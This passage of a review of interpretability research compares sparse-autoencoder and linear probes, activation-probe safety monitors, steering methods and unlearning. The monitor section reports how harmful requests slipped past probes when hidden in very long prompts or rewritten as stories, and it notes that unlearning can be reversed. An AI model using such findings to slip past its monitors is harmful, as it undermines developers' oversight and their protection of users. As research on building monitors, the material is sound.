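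The reason the SAE probes lost is less clear. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE would need many latents to express it. Or it may be a simple combination whose parts this SAE missed or blurred together. Smith and colleagues had expected SAE probes to win because they assumed a sparse probe would rely on the real signal rather than coincidental patterns in the training data, but they came to doubt this. Sparsity limits how many patterns a probe can use, regardless of whether they are the right ones. For example, an SAE can have a clear latent for question marks. If question marks predict harmlessness in the training set, a sparse probe is as likely to use that latent as one for violence, and perhaps more likely.

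Other groups had similar results at about the same time. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained linear probes to recognise when a model was deceiving someone. According to Smith and colleagues, the Apollo team also tried SAE probes, which did worse than the linear ones. *Steering LLMs?* found difference-in-means far better than SAEs at detecting concepts.

### The dispute over pooling

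Anthropic researchers had reported more encouraging results in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., October 2024). They trained detectors for prompts related to biological weapons, first on a small 18-layer model and then on Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained their SAEs on text with extra biology so that the dictionary would cover the subject in more detail.

Their most important choice was max-pooling, which records the highest value each latent reaches anywhere in the prompt instead of only its value at the last token. A latent that responds strongly to one dangerous phrase in the middle of a long request then counts fully, even if it is inactive by the end. They also max-pooled the raw activations for the linear probe, to treat the two methods alike. The SAE detectors did about as well as the linear ones or slightly better on machine-written test prompts,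 but linear probes on the last token did slightly better on prompts written by people.

Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results from a lab meeting. They recommended raw activations as a strong baseline for anyone who cared mainly about accuracy, but they had found a setting where SAEs were at least competitive.

Subhash and Josh's first results supported the same conclusion. Their post, originally titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", covered a little over 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time across datasets and training sizes, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. When the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels, SAE probes won on more than 40% of datasets. Subhash and Josh later added a notice at the top of the post saying their results had become substantially more negative.

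In a follow-up, Subhash and Josh describe being fooled several times by promising SAE results that vanished when they worked harder on the baseline. Some of the SAEs' gains on noisy data came from comparing the best test scores of each type of method. When Subhash and Josh had to choose a method by its validation score, they could not reliably tell which would do better on a given dataset, so a practitioner could not have achieved those gains either.

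They made a similar correction to the pooling experiment. Max-pooling suits SAE latents, because a high value of a latent is supposed to mean that something specific is present. It suits raw activations badly, because a single entry of an activation usually means nothing in particular, and its highest value might come from a comma. Giving both methods the same treatment had therefore put the baseline at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues built a linear baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, now usually called an attention probe. Write $x_t$ for the activation of token $t$. The probe's score for the prompt is

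$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\,x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{\,x_u\cdot q}}$$

Training sets two directions, $v$ and $q$. The direction $v$ measures how strongly each token indicates the concept, and $q$ determines each token's weight $a_t$. The weights for a prompt add up to 1. If one insult decides whether a message is hate speech, the probe can learn to give that word most of the weight.

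The paper tested the different approaches on a random sample of its datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. When the SAE latents were max-pooled but the baselines still used only the last token, the SAE probes' win rate rose to 19.6%. When both could pool over tokens, it fell to 8.7%, so the better baseline removed more than half of the SAEs' apparent benefit, but not all of it. The counts are small. The paper describes the sample as 60 datasets but lists scores for 46, and the percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46.

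On a dataset of hateful messages, the best SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for the last-token linear probe and 0.81 for the attention probe. On a dataset of happy tweets, the best SAE probe scored 0.853, the last-token probe 0.79 and the attention probe 0.851, so the SAE probe's lead over the attention probe was too small to be meaningful. On both datasets, pooling across tokens accounted for most of the SAE probe's improvement over the last-token probe.

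The same objection applies to *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reported that SAEs beat the baselines on safety-related datasets. Its SAE classifier used every latent in the dictionary, pooled over tokens and converted to on or off, while its baselines used a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the on-or-off conversion in their own pooled experiment, it made the SAE probes worse.

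One of the Anthropic results is still hard to reconcile with the others. Bricken and colleagues tested their detectors on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or converted into base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. The SAE detector had an AUROC of 0.96 and the linear one 0.90, the opposite of what happened with the "living room" latent. Both results may be correct, because the SAEs were trained on different data and a detector that pools many latents can still work when one of them fails. But the Anthropic comparison used only one dataset and had no margins of error. Bricken and colleagues also suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of detector. It is unclear how much of the six-point gap comes from the SAE until someone tries that on the translated prompts.

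Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the residual $x-\hat{x}$, the part of the activation that their SAEs failed to reconstruct, and added its output to the latents. This closed the gap in cases where the latents had done worse than raw activations. The residual alone detected dangerous prompts about as well as the latents did. They suggest that the sparsity penalty makes latents weaker than they should be, which would leave a faint copy of each one in the residual. Whatever the reason, useful information can remain in the residual even when an SAE reconstructs most of an activation.

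SAEs did better when the detector had to be small enough for a person to read. Bricken and colleagues trained decision trees, which classify a prompt with a short series of yes-or-no checks, on SAE latents and on raw activations. The trees that used latents were more accurate, but both kinds were less accurate than logistic regression. An SAE may therefore be worth using when someone needs to inspect every step of the decision and can accept more errors.

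### Probes as monitors

The linear probe's strong results have had practical consequences for companies that want to catch dangerous requests to their chatbots. The obvious method is to have another language model read each conversation, but doing this for every user is expensive. A probe adds only a few calculations, because the chatbot already computes the activations that the probe uses. In this comparison, the probe now represents methods that look inside the model, and its competitor is a black-box method that reads the same text.

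In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using examples written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets, most of them written by people. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of prompted or fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used roughly a millionth of the computation. Larger models with a good prompt were more accurate.

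AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a monitor has to use one. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are high-stakes. The probe would catch 43 and the language model 55, and each would also flag about 999 harmless ones. Either could be used to select conversations for closer review, but not reasonably to block users by itself.

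The probes also made silly mistakes. One flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but no longer did so once the researchers deleted the word "emergency". The probes improved when their training data included 32 examples from the setting where they would be used, and with more examples they outperformed even the best prompted model. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so this does not show that probes would outperform those models with equal data. Another limitation is that GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, although people who checked its labels mostly agreed with them.

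OpenAI researchers got a somewhat different result with GPT-4o, where some probes, including SAE-based ones, outperformed prompting without such adjustments. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because those probes were trained on real data closer to the test data, and they had put more effort into their own prompts.

By January 2026, Google had deployed probes in its own products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The earlier probes it describes include the attention probe, which Kantamneni and colleagues had built to make the comparison with SAEs fairer.

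The simple versions did poorly on long prompts. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the average dilutes the signal from the harmful tokens. For example, if each token in a 100-token harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1, the average in a 200-token prompt is 2, which is clearly suspicious. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is −0.999, almost the same as without the request. The attention probe can in principle give more weight to the important tokens, but when trained only on short prompts, it still missed 88% of these attacks.

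The researchers' solution was to calculate a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and use the highest result:

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j\,v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the harm score of token $j$, and $a_j$ is the weight that the probe gives it. In the example, the window score is 5 however long the prompt is. But taking a maximum can cause more false alarms on longer prompts, because they contain more harmless passages that might score highly. An older linear probe that took the maximum of a moving average flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts.

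Kramár and colleagues used a weighted error rate as their overall score, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Weighted error | Missed attacks in long prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 33.9% |
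| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Windowed attention probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 41.8% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |

In the paper's results, Flash and Pro ranked ahead of every probe, although its text claims that one probe outperformed all the language models. The differences at the top are small and the uncertainty is wide, so the best probes can fairly be called about as accurate as the language models, and they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked well, but it made training 22 times as expensive, so the researchers preferred a design that could learn from short ones.

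Combining a probe with a language model worked better than using either alone. The probe can decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to the language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than Flash or the probe alone, though the error bars again overlapped. It cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every prompt. McKenzie and colleagues also found that combinations usually did better than either method at the same cost, even when the language model was the weaker of the two, which suggests that probes and language models make different mistakes.

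Determined attackers can still get past both the windowed probe and Flash. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as parts of a story, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. The probe did better than Flash on familiar jailbreaks, missing 2.4% compared with 8.7%.

In both studies, the monitors judged text that a language model could also read, and the probes' most reliable advantage was that they cost less to run. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from the activations. A probe that detected such a state would provide information that a monitor reading the text could not, whatever its budget.

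## Do internal edits steer a model better than prompting or fine-tuning?

In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model began mentioning the bridge in its answers. This is stronger evidence than detection because it shows that the latent affects what the model writes.

You can also get a chatbot to talk about a bridge by asking it to, or by fine-tuning it on a few dozen examples. Even if a latent causes a behaviour, editing it can be a worse way to control that behaviour than prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on the same concepts and found that prompting worked best.

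### How AxBench scores a steered answer

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of published SAE latents, for example "error messages related to system calls and file operations". They sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For every concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 answers to ordinary instructions, working the concept into each one. For contrast, the researchers collected 72 unsteered answers from the Gemma model to other instructions. Together, the 144 examples for each concept cost less than a cent.

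An SAE needs none of these examples, because somebody has already trained and labelled it. The other internal methods learn from them. Several end up with a single direction $w$, and steer by adding a multiple of it to the activation $h$ of every token at the chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Difference-in-means gives such a direction directly. For a linear probe, the direction $w$ is the probe's weights, and for an SAE, it is the latent's decoder column. The fine-tuning methods, including LoRA, instead train the model to produce the 72 answers that contain the concept. LoReFT does this by learning small edits to the activations. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to include the concept in every answer, and the researchers put it before the user's request.

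An edit does nothing if its strength $\alpha$ is too low, and makes the model repeat itself or ignore the question if it is too high. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported the score on the other five.

GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers. It gave each one 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it responded to the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

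$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{r}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

If any of the three scores is 0, $S$ is 0. Mikkel Godsk Jørgensen and Lars Kai Hansen reused the benchmark in *Steering LLMs?* and give some examples. When they steered Gemma-2-9B towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 2 for the response to the instruction, so $S$ was 3 / (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5. When they steered it towards ornithology and asked about the history of Walt Disney, it described him as a "mousey-looking bird" whose parents were thrushes. The judge gave this 0 for the concept, even though the answer mentioned birds, so $S$ was 0.

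An answer scores 0 if any of its three marks is 0, and at least 1 otherwise. Answers steered with SAEs averaged 0.165, so at least five in six of them scored 0.

### The results

The following scores are averages over the four layers. A dash means that the method doesn't apply to the task.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
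| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Prompting clearly outperformed LoReFT only in the larger model. Both scored about 0.71 in Gemma-2-2B, but in Gemma-2-9B prompting scored 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77. LoRA scored slightly lower in the 9B model than in the 2B model.

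Wu and colleagues also tried the method Anthropic had used, which sets the latent to a fixed value instead of adding its direction to the activation. This halved the SAEs' average to 0.088.

### Good detectors that steer badly

The linear probe detected concepts as well as difference-in-means did, but its steering score was less than half as high. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The concept $c$ adds to the first of them, and some unrelated fluctuation $n$ adds to both:

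$$x_1 = c + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The best detector computes $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $c$ exactly, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. Steering along that direction raises $x_1$, as the concept does, but also lowers $x_2$, which the concept does not change. Difference-in-means averages out the fluctuation and gives $(1, 0)$, the direction the concept adds. This direction is noisier for detection but better for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2014 neuroimaging paper by Haufe and colleagues that makes the same point about weights in brain-scan classifiers.

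SAEs avoid this problem because they detect with the encoder and steer with the decoder, but they had another in how latents were matched to concepts. The AUROC was 0.695 when Wu and colleagues used the latent whose label matched the concept, and it rose to 0.917 when they searched the dictionary for the latent that best separated the training examples. The dictionary evidently contained a good detector for many of these concepts that matching by label had missed. But the steering score didn't improve.

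An AUROC of 0.917 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that only counted how often each word appeared in a text got 0.914. Text written by GPT-4o-mini on request probably contains telltale words, which makes the detection half of AxBench fairly easy.

To address the split between detection and steering, Wu and colleagues trained one direction to do both. Their method, ReFT-r1, measures how strongly each token's activation points along $w$, takes the average $m$ of the $k$ largest values in the text, and adds $mw$ to every activation. Training adjusts $w$ so that this edit makes the example answers more likely, and penalises any response to tokens outside the top $k$. The direction must therefore be active where the concept occurs and cause the model to write about it. Once trained, ReFT-r1 steers by adding a single vector, as difference-in-means does, but it scored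 more than twice as high.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' failure. The machine-written labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. A wrong label puts SAEs at a disadvantage, even though the concepts come from an SAE's own dictionary. The other methods learn the labelled concept from examples, while the SAE has to steer with a latent for something else.

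Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that even an accurate label can mislead, because it describes what activates a latent and not what the latent does. They propose to measure the effect directly. They first work out which 20 tokens the latent's decoder direction promotes most. Then they run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified, and find the token among the 20 that now ranks highest in the model's predictions. If that token has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and probability $p$, they calculate

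$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

The output score is $P$ with the latent amplified minus $P$ without amplification. Most tokens have a tiny probability after a neutral opening, so the score is roughly the probability of the token that the latent most promotes, measured with the latent amplified. One latent in a late layer of Gemma-2-2B promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. When this latent was amplified by a well-chosen amount, the model continued "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess. A latent in an early layer responds strongly to the word "primary" but has an output score close to zero. Amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word were "primary".

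Latents in early layers mostly had effects like the second, and latents that both responded to a word and promoted it were rare. This would explain why choosing latents by how well they detect a concept didn't help in AxBench. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, the latents that best match a behaviour statistically are not the best at producing it.

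Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B and left out latents with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement, but the filter is responsible for only part of it. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain appeared in the rerun without the filter. They suggest that they may have sampled different instructions, or that the judge is unstable. Over 500 concepts, the effects of sampling different instructions should mostly average out, so an unnoticed difference in the set-up seems more likely. Whatever the cause, small differences between AxBench scores from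 different papers mean little.

The filter also drops any concept whose latent fails, rather than finding a better latent for it, and averages the SAE's score over the rest. The scores for LoRA and prompting still cover all 500 concepts. A concept like hair, which a few specific words express, may be easier for every method, so a fair comparison would score the baselines only on the concepts that the filter keeps.

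The output score is still useful for steering with an SAE because it helps identify latents that won't work before anyone tries them. Computing it takes one run of the model and no labelled examples.

### The 2026 rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the machine-written labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange. They ran posts from 11 of its forums, on subjects from cooking to law, through Gemma-2-9B and recorded how often each latent was active in each post. For every latent and tag, they calculated an F1 score, which is high only if the latent is active in most posts with the tag and in few posts without it. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

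For several forums, the chosen latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. On the judge's marks for including the concept alone, the gap with prompting mostly closed, so the SAEs now lost mainly on fluency and on answering the question. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents controlled damage to the model, which they think makes it less useful in products than in research. In one example of the trade-off, they steered the model towards dinosaurs and asked it to name a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. It suggested "Mesozoic Mayhem", which the judge scored 1.5.

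The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. They compared their latents' score on those tags with LoRA's earlier score on AxBench's labels. A tag like "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a label about system calls. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the labels, and LoRA might well have done so too.

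The rebuttal also tested only concepts that the SAE represents well, since it kept the 50 closest matches. AxBench instead measured how well each method could produce concepts from a fixed list. The rebuttal shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, and gives a way to find them, but these may not include one for the particular concept someone needs.

Jørgensen and Hansen also attribute the SAEs' poor showing to tuning. They write that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all latents, whereas they themselves tuned it for each. This appears to be mistaken, because Wu and colleagues report in *AxBench* that they chose the strength separately for every method and concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did search more thoroughly, with 20 strengths and 20 instructions for each latent. But when they applied that search to 100 random latents with their original labels, the scores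 were largely consistent with AxBench's low ones. Better tuning therefore can't explain much of their improvement, but the choice of latents and labels can.

In a further test, the researchers kept the original labels and compared their chosen latents with random ones. The chosen latents steered better even without the output-score filter, which helped only modestly. So a close match between a latent and a human tag predicted better steering, although choosing latents by detection had failed in AxBench. This may be because the tags cover broad topics in long posts written by people, while AxBench's examples were short and artificial. When the researchers tried another model, Llama-3.1-8B, they could not steer it well with its SAEs.

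Both studies depend on the judge, which makes mistakes. For example, it gave a concept score of 0 when a latent for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish. Jørgensen and Hansen asked a small group of Danish students to rate some answers. The students generally gave higher scores than GPT-4o-mini on some criteria, but did not clearly favour one steering method over another.

### Is prompting a fair rival?

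Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train chatbots specifically to follow instructions, while SAEs get no comparable training. Prompting works better on the 9B model than on the 2B model, which fits this view, since larger models usually follow instructions better.

The objection matters little for a practical decision, because someone who wants a chatbot to mention a topic can use all the training the developer has already done. Prompting also had less tuning than the internal methods in AxBench. GPT-4o-mini wrote one prompt for each concept, which the researchers scored without revision, whereas they could choose among 14 strengths for each steering direction.

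The objection is stronger when the question is whether an SAE has found something real. If amplifying a latent reliably makes the model write about dinosaurs, the latent affects what the model writes about, no matter how well a prompt does the same thing. AxBench's ranking doesn't show whether that claim is true. The appropriate baseline for it is a random direction of the same length, or a latent with an unrelated label.

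AxBench's choice of task also favours prompting. Each concept is a short description, and the judge checks whether the answer reflects it. Some behaviours are hard to describe, and models will refuse or ignore some requests. A later section covers cases where prompting fails.

In AxBench, SAEs also steered models worse than LoReFT, LoRA, ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means. None of these methods steers by giving the model an instruction, so the unfairness of comparing SAEs with prompting can't explain these results.

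LoRA itself may have been a weak baseline. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 on AxBench's 500 concepts for Gemma-2-2B, where Wu and colleagues got about 0.64. The new score is also well above the original score for prompting. It comes from the best of four learning rates, with the same rate used for all 500 concepts, so luck in choosing the rate can't account for much of the difference. Nobody appears to have repeated this on Gemma-2-9B, the model in the rebuttal, but matching the original LoRA score there may not mean much.

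### Edits that imitate a prompt

A prompt also works by changing activations, so in principle an internal edit could have exactly the same effect. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured these changes by running a model twice over an answer it had written under a steering prompt, once with the prompt and once without. The difference in activations at each token is the prompt's edit. With a prompt for flattery in Llama-3.2-3B, the edit was large at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

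Their method therefore lets the strength depend on the token:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_i\cdot u + b)\,w$$

Here $w$ is the steering direction, as before, and $u$ and $b$ determine how strongly to apply it at token $i$. The most successful version trains all three at every layer so that the edited activations match those the prompt produces.

Two other methods from 2025 had already come closer to matching prompting. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* introduced RePS, which trains a vector on pairs of answers with and without the concept, so that applying it in one direction favours answers with the concept and applying it in the other favours answers without it. *HyperSteer* trains a second network to produce a vector from a steering prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte collected scores for layer 20 of both Gemma models.

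| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference-in-means, one fixed vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| RePS, one fixed vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| One fixed vector, trained to match the prompt's activations | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Token-dependent edits at every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The scores for fixed vectors help explain why SAEs lost. In Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means and the two trained vectors all add one vector at one layer, yet their scores range from 0.322 to 0.903. Adding a single vector can evidently steer this model quite well, so the SAEs' poor results come largely from the directions they supply. Unlike SAE latents, however, the trained vectors need examples of the wanted behaviour for every new concept.

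The lead over prompting should be treated with some caution. In Gemma-2-9B it is 0.045, and the prompting score comes from the original AxBench run. In Gemma-2-2B the lead is larger, but the answers address the question noticeably less well.

Prompting did better than internal edits on instructions about format and language, such as a request for an answer in three sections. In Gemma-2-9B, the prompt succeeded 86% of the time and the best edit 72%, but the two did about equally well in Gemma-2-2B. Some of these instructions contain a number, and a single vector for "use several sections" can't specify how many. Heyman and Vandeputte got the best results by adding an edit to a prompt, which succeeded 93% of the time in Gemma-2-9B with almost no loss of coherence.

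Edits of this type can now compete with prompting on some tasks, but they do so by reproducing the effects of prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte needed successful prompts, or answers that already showed the concept, to train their edits. A single direction per layer reproduces much of the effect of a prompt for flattery, which is some evidence about how prompts work. This result doesn't show that an unsupervised dictionary such as an SAE would have found those directions.

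SAEs have since outperformed other internal edits in some cases. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used AxBench's scoring to steer text towards six levels of thinking, from remembering facts to creating something new. Edits to sparse features beat edits to ordinary activations on five of the six levels. Some margins were small, such as 1.399 against 1.389 for "evaluate".

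### Removing knowledge from a model

Researchers can also push a latent in the opposite direction to stop a model from using something it knows. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model to distort its activations on dangerous text while keeping them the same on ordinary text.

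A model can get one in four questions right by guessing, so Farrell and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. The original Gemma-2B answered 44% of the 1,273 questions correctly, but only 13.5% in every order.

One of these questions was about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats that live near people. A latent for natural selection and adaptation was active on the correct option. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. When they set it to about −20 wherever it had been active, the model became equally confident in a wrong answer, with very little effect on other text. The edit worked only by pushing the activation far in the opposite direction, not by removing the latent's contribution, which makes it doubtful that the model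 stored the fact in that latent.

Editing 10 to 50 SAE latents at once could make Gemma-2-2B fail as many of the dangerous questions as RMU did. The edits harmed its answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but they increased its prediction error on ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues conclude that SAEs or the methods of editing them would have to improve greatly to compete with fine-tuning.

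They also ran a control in which the encoder still determined when to edit, but the edit pushed the activation along the decoder direction of a randomly chosen latent. In Gemma-2-2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage, so the original latents' directions mattered. In the original Gemma-2B, the random directions worked just as well. The SAE seems to have served there as a detector for biology questions, and almost any large disturbance made the model answer them incorrectly.

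Fine-tuning may not have removed the knowledge either. After RMU, the original Gemma-2B chose option A for 62% of the questions, which looks more like disruption than a loss of knowledge. Earlier in 2024, Arditi and Chughtai found that they could restore a significant part of the lost knowledge by deleting a single direction from an RMU model's activations. The SAE edits are even easier to undo because they don't change the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edits, so the method could only protect a model that people access through a company's servers.

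## How well can a model's behaviour be predicted without looking inside?

Predicting a model's behaviour tests an explanation more directly than changing that behaviour by steering, because anyone who knows how the model arrives at its answers should be able to predict the next one. The baseline is a behavioural surrogate, which makes its predictions using only the model's past answers.

In the basic task, a predictor sees inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and the model's answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$, then predicts the model's answers to new inputs. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this task forward simulation when the predictor also sees an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees one input, the model's answer and an explanation, and predicts what the model would do if part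 of the input changed.

### Predicting from ten past answers

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a version of the task in which they knew the correct explanation because they had trained it into the models. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule, which was new for most copies. Some models recommend whether to buy a car described by ten fields, such as its price, colour and fuel economy. Others decide whether to watch a film or whether a request breaks a policy. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the ten fields. A one-field rule might be to buy any car that does 32 miles per gallon or less.

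The researchers trained each model on 100,000 examples and kept it only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of new ones. They then gave a predictor ten random inputs with the model's answers and used it to predict the model's answers to 90 more.

The simplest surrogate always gives the answer that was more common among the ten inputs. It is right about 48% of the time, because the rules produce roughly as many yeses as noes. A nearest-neighbour predictor copies the answer of the most similar of the ten inputs, which raises the accuracy to 65.1%. It treats all ten fields as relevant, so it rates two cars that differ only in fuel economy as almost identical, even if fuel economy alone determines the answer.

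A better surrogate searches for the rule. Zhong and colleagues' program generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards every tree that gets any of the ten answers wrong, and takes a vote among the rest. If a random tree matches each answer about half the time, roughly one in $2^{10}$ remains, or about 200 trees. Their vote predicts 77.1% of new answers correctly without using a language model.

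In the last surrogate, GPT-5.1 reads the ten examples and writes down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to the new inputs. This surrogate scores 75.0%. The tree vote has an unfair advantage over it because the designers of the tree vote built in the fact that the rule was a tree, while GPT-5.1 was asked only for a rule or pattern.

Accuracy is much lower when the rule is more complicated. GPT-5.1 gets 94.4% with one-field rules but 57.2% with four-field rules, where copying the nearest neighbour gets 59.0%. A four-field tree has 16 possible outcomes, so ten examples can't cover them all.

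### N-gram rules picked in hindsight

Predicting a model's next word is harder than predicting a yes or no, but simple statistics do surprisingly well. An n-gram rule predicts the next token by counting what followed similar text in the training data. For a pattern of tokens $\alpha$ and a possible next token $t$, the rule's probability is

$$R_\alpha(t) = \frac{\text{times } \alpha \text{ is followed by } t}{\text{times } \alpha \text{ is followed by anything}}$$

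In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) built 378 rules for predicting the next token by keeping, dropping or replacing with a wildcard each of the last seven tokens. He compared the rules with a 160-million-parameter model he trained on children's stories. After "Roxy loved to", for example, both the model and the rule for any word followed by "loved to" predict "play". The best rule's top prediction matched the model's for 78% of tokens. The figure was 79% with a different measure of closeness, and 68% for a larger model trained on Wikipedia.

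However, Nguyen chose the best rule for each token after seeing the model's prediction, whereas someone trying to predict the model has to choose beforehand. A single fixed rule, which uses the longest match of up to seven tokens found in the training data, agreed with the story model only 56.7% of the time. The other 21 points come from choosing among many rules when the model's prediction is already known. Nguyen calls the rules a description of the model's predictions, not an explanation, because explaining them would require knowing in advance which rule applies.

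The study is from 2024 and its models were tiny even then, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. Nguyen's more lasting result is that the rules tended to fit best on text where five copies of the same model, each trained with the data in a different order, agreed with one another. A surrogate can do well on such text without having learned anything particular to one model.

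### Asking the model to predict itself

Researchers can also ask the model to predict its own behaviour, without looking inside it. The same weights produce both the prediction and the behaviour, so the model might have privileged access, meaning information about itself that nobody could learn from its past answers.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, such as whether its answer to a given prompt would be an even number or what the answer's second character would be. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same kind of questions about Llama. If the forecasts depended only on the training data, the more capable GPT-4o should have done at least as well. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5%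 of the time and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also had an advantage in predicting itself, with 49.4% accuracy compared with Llama's 36.6%.

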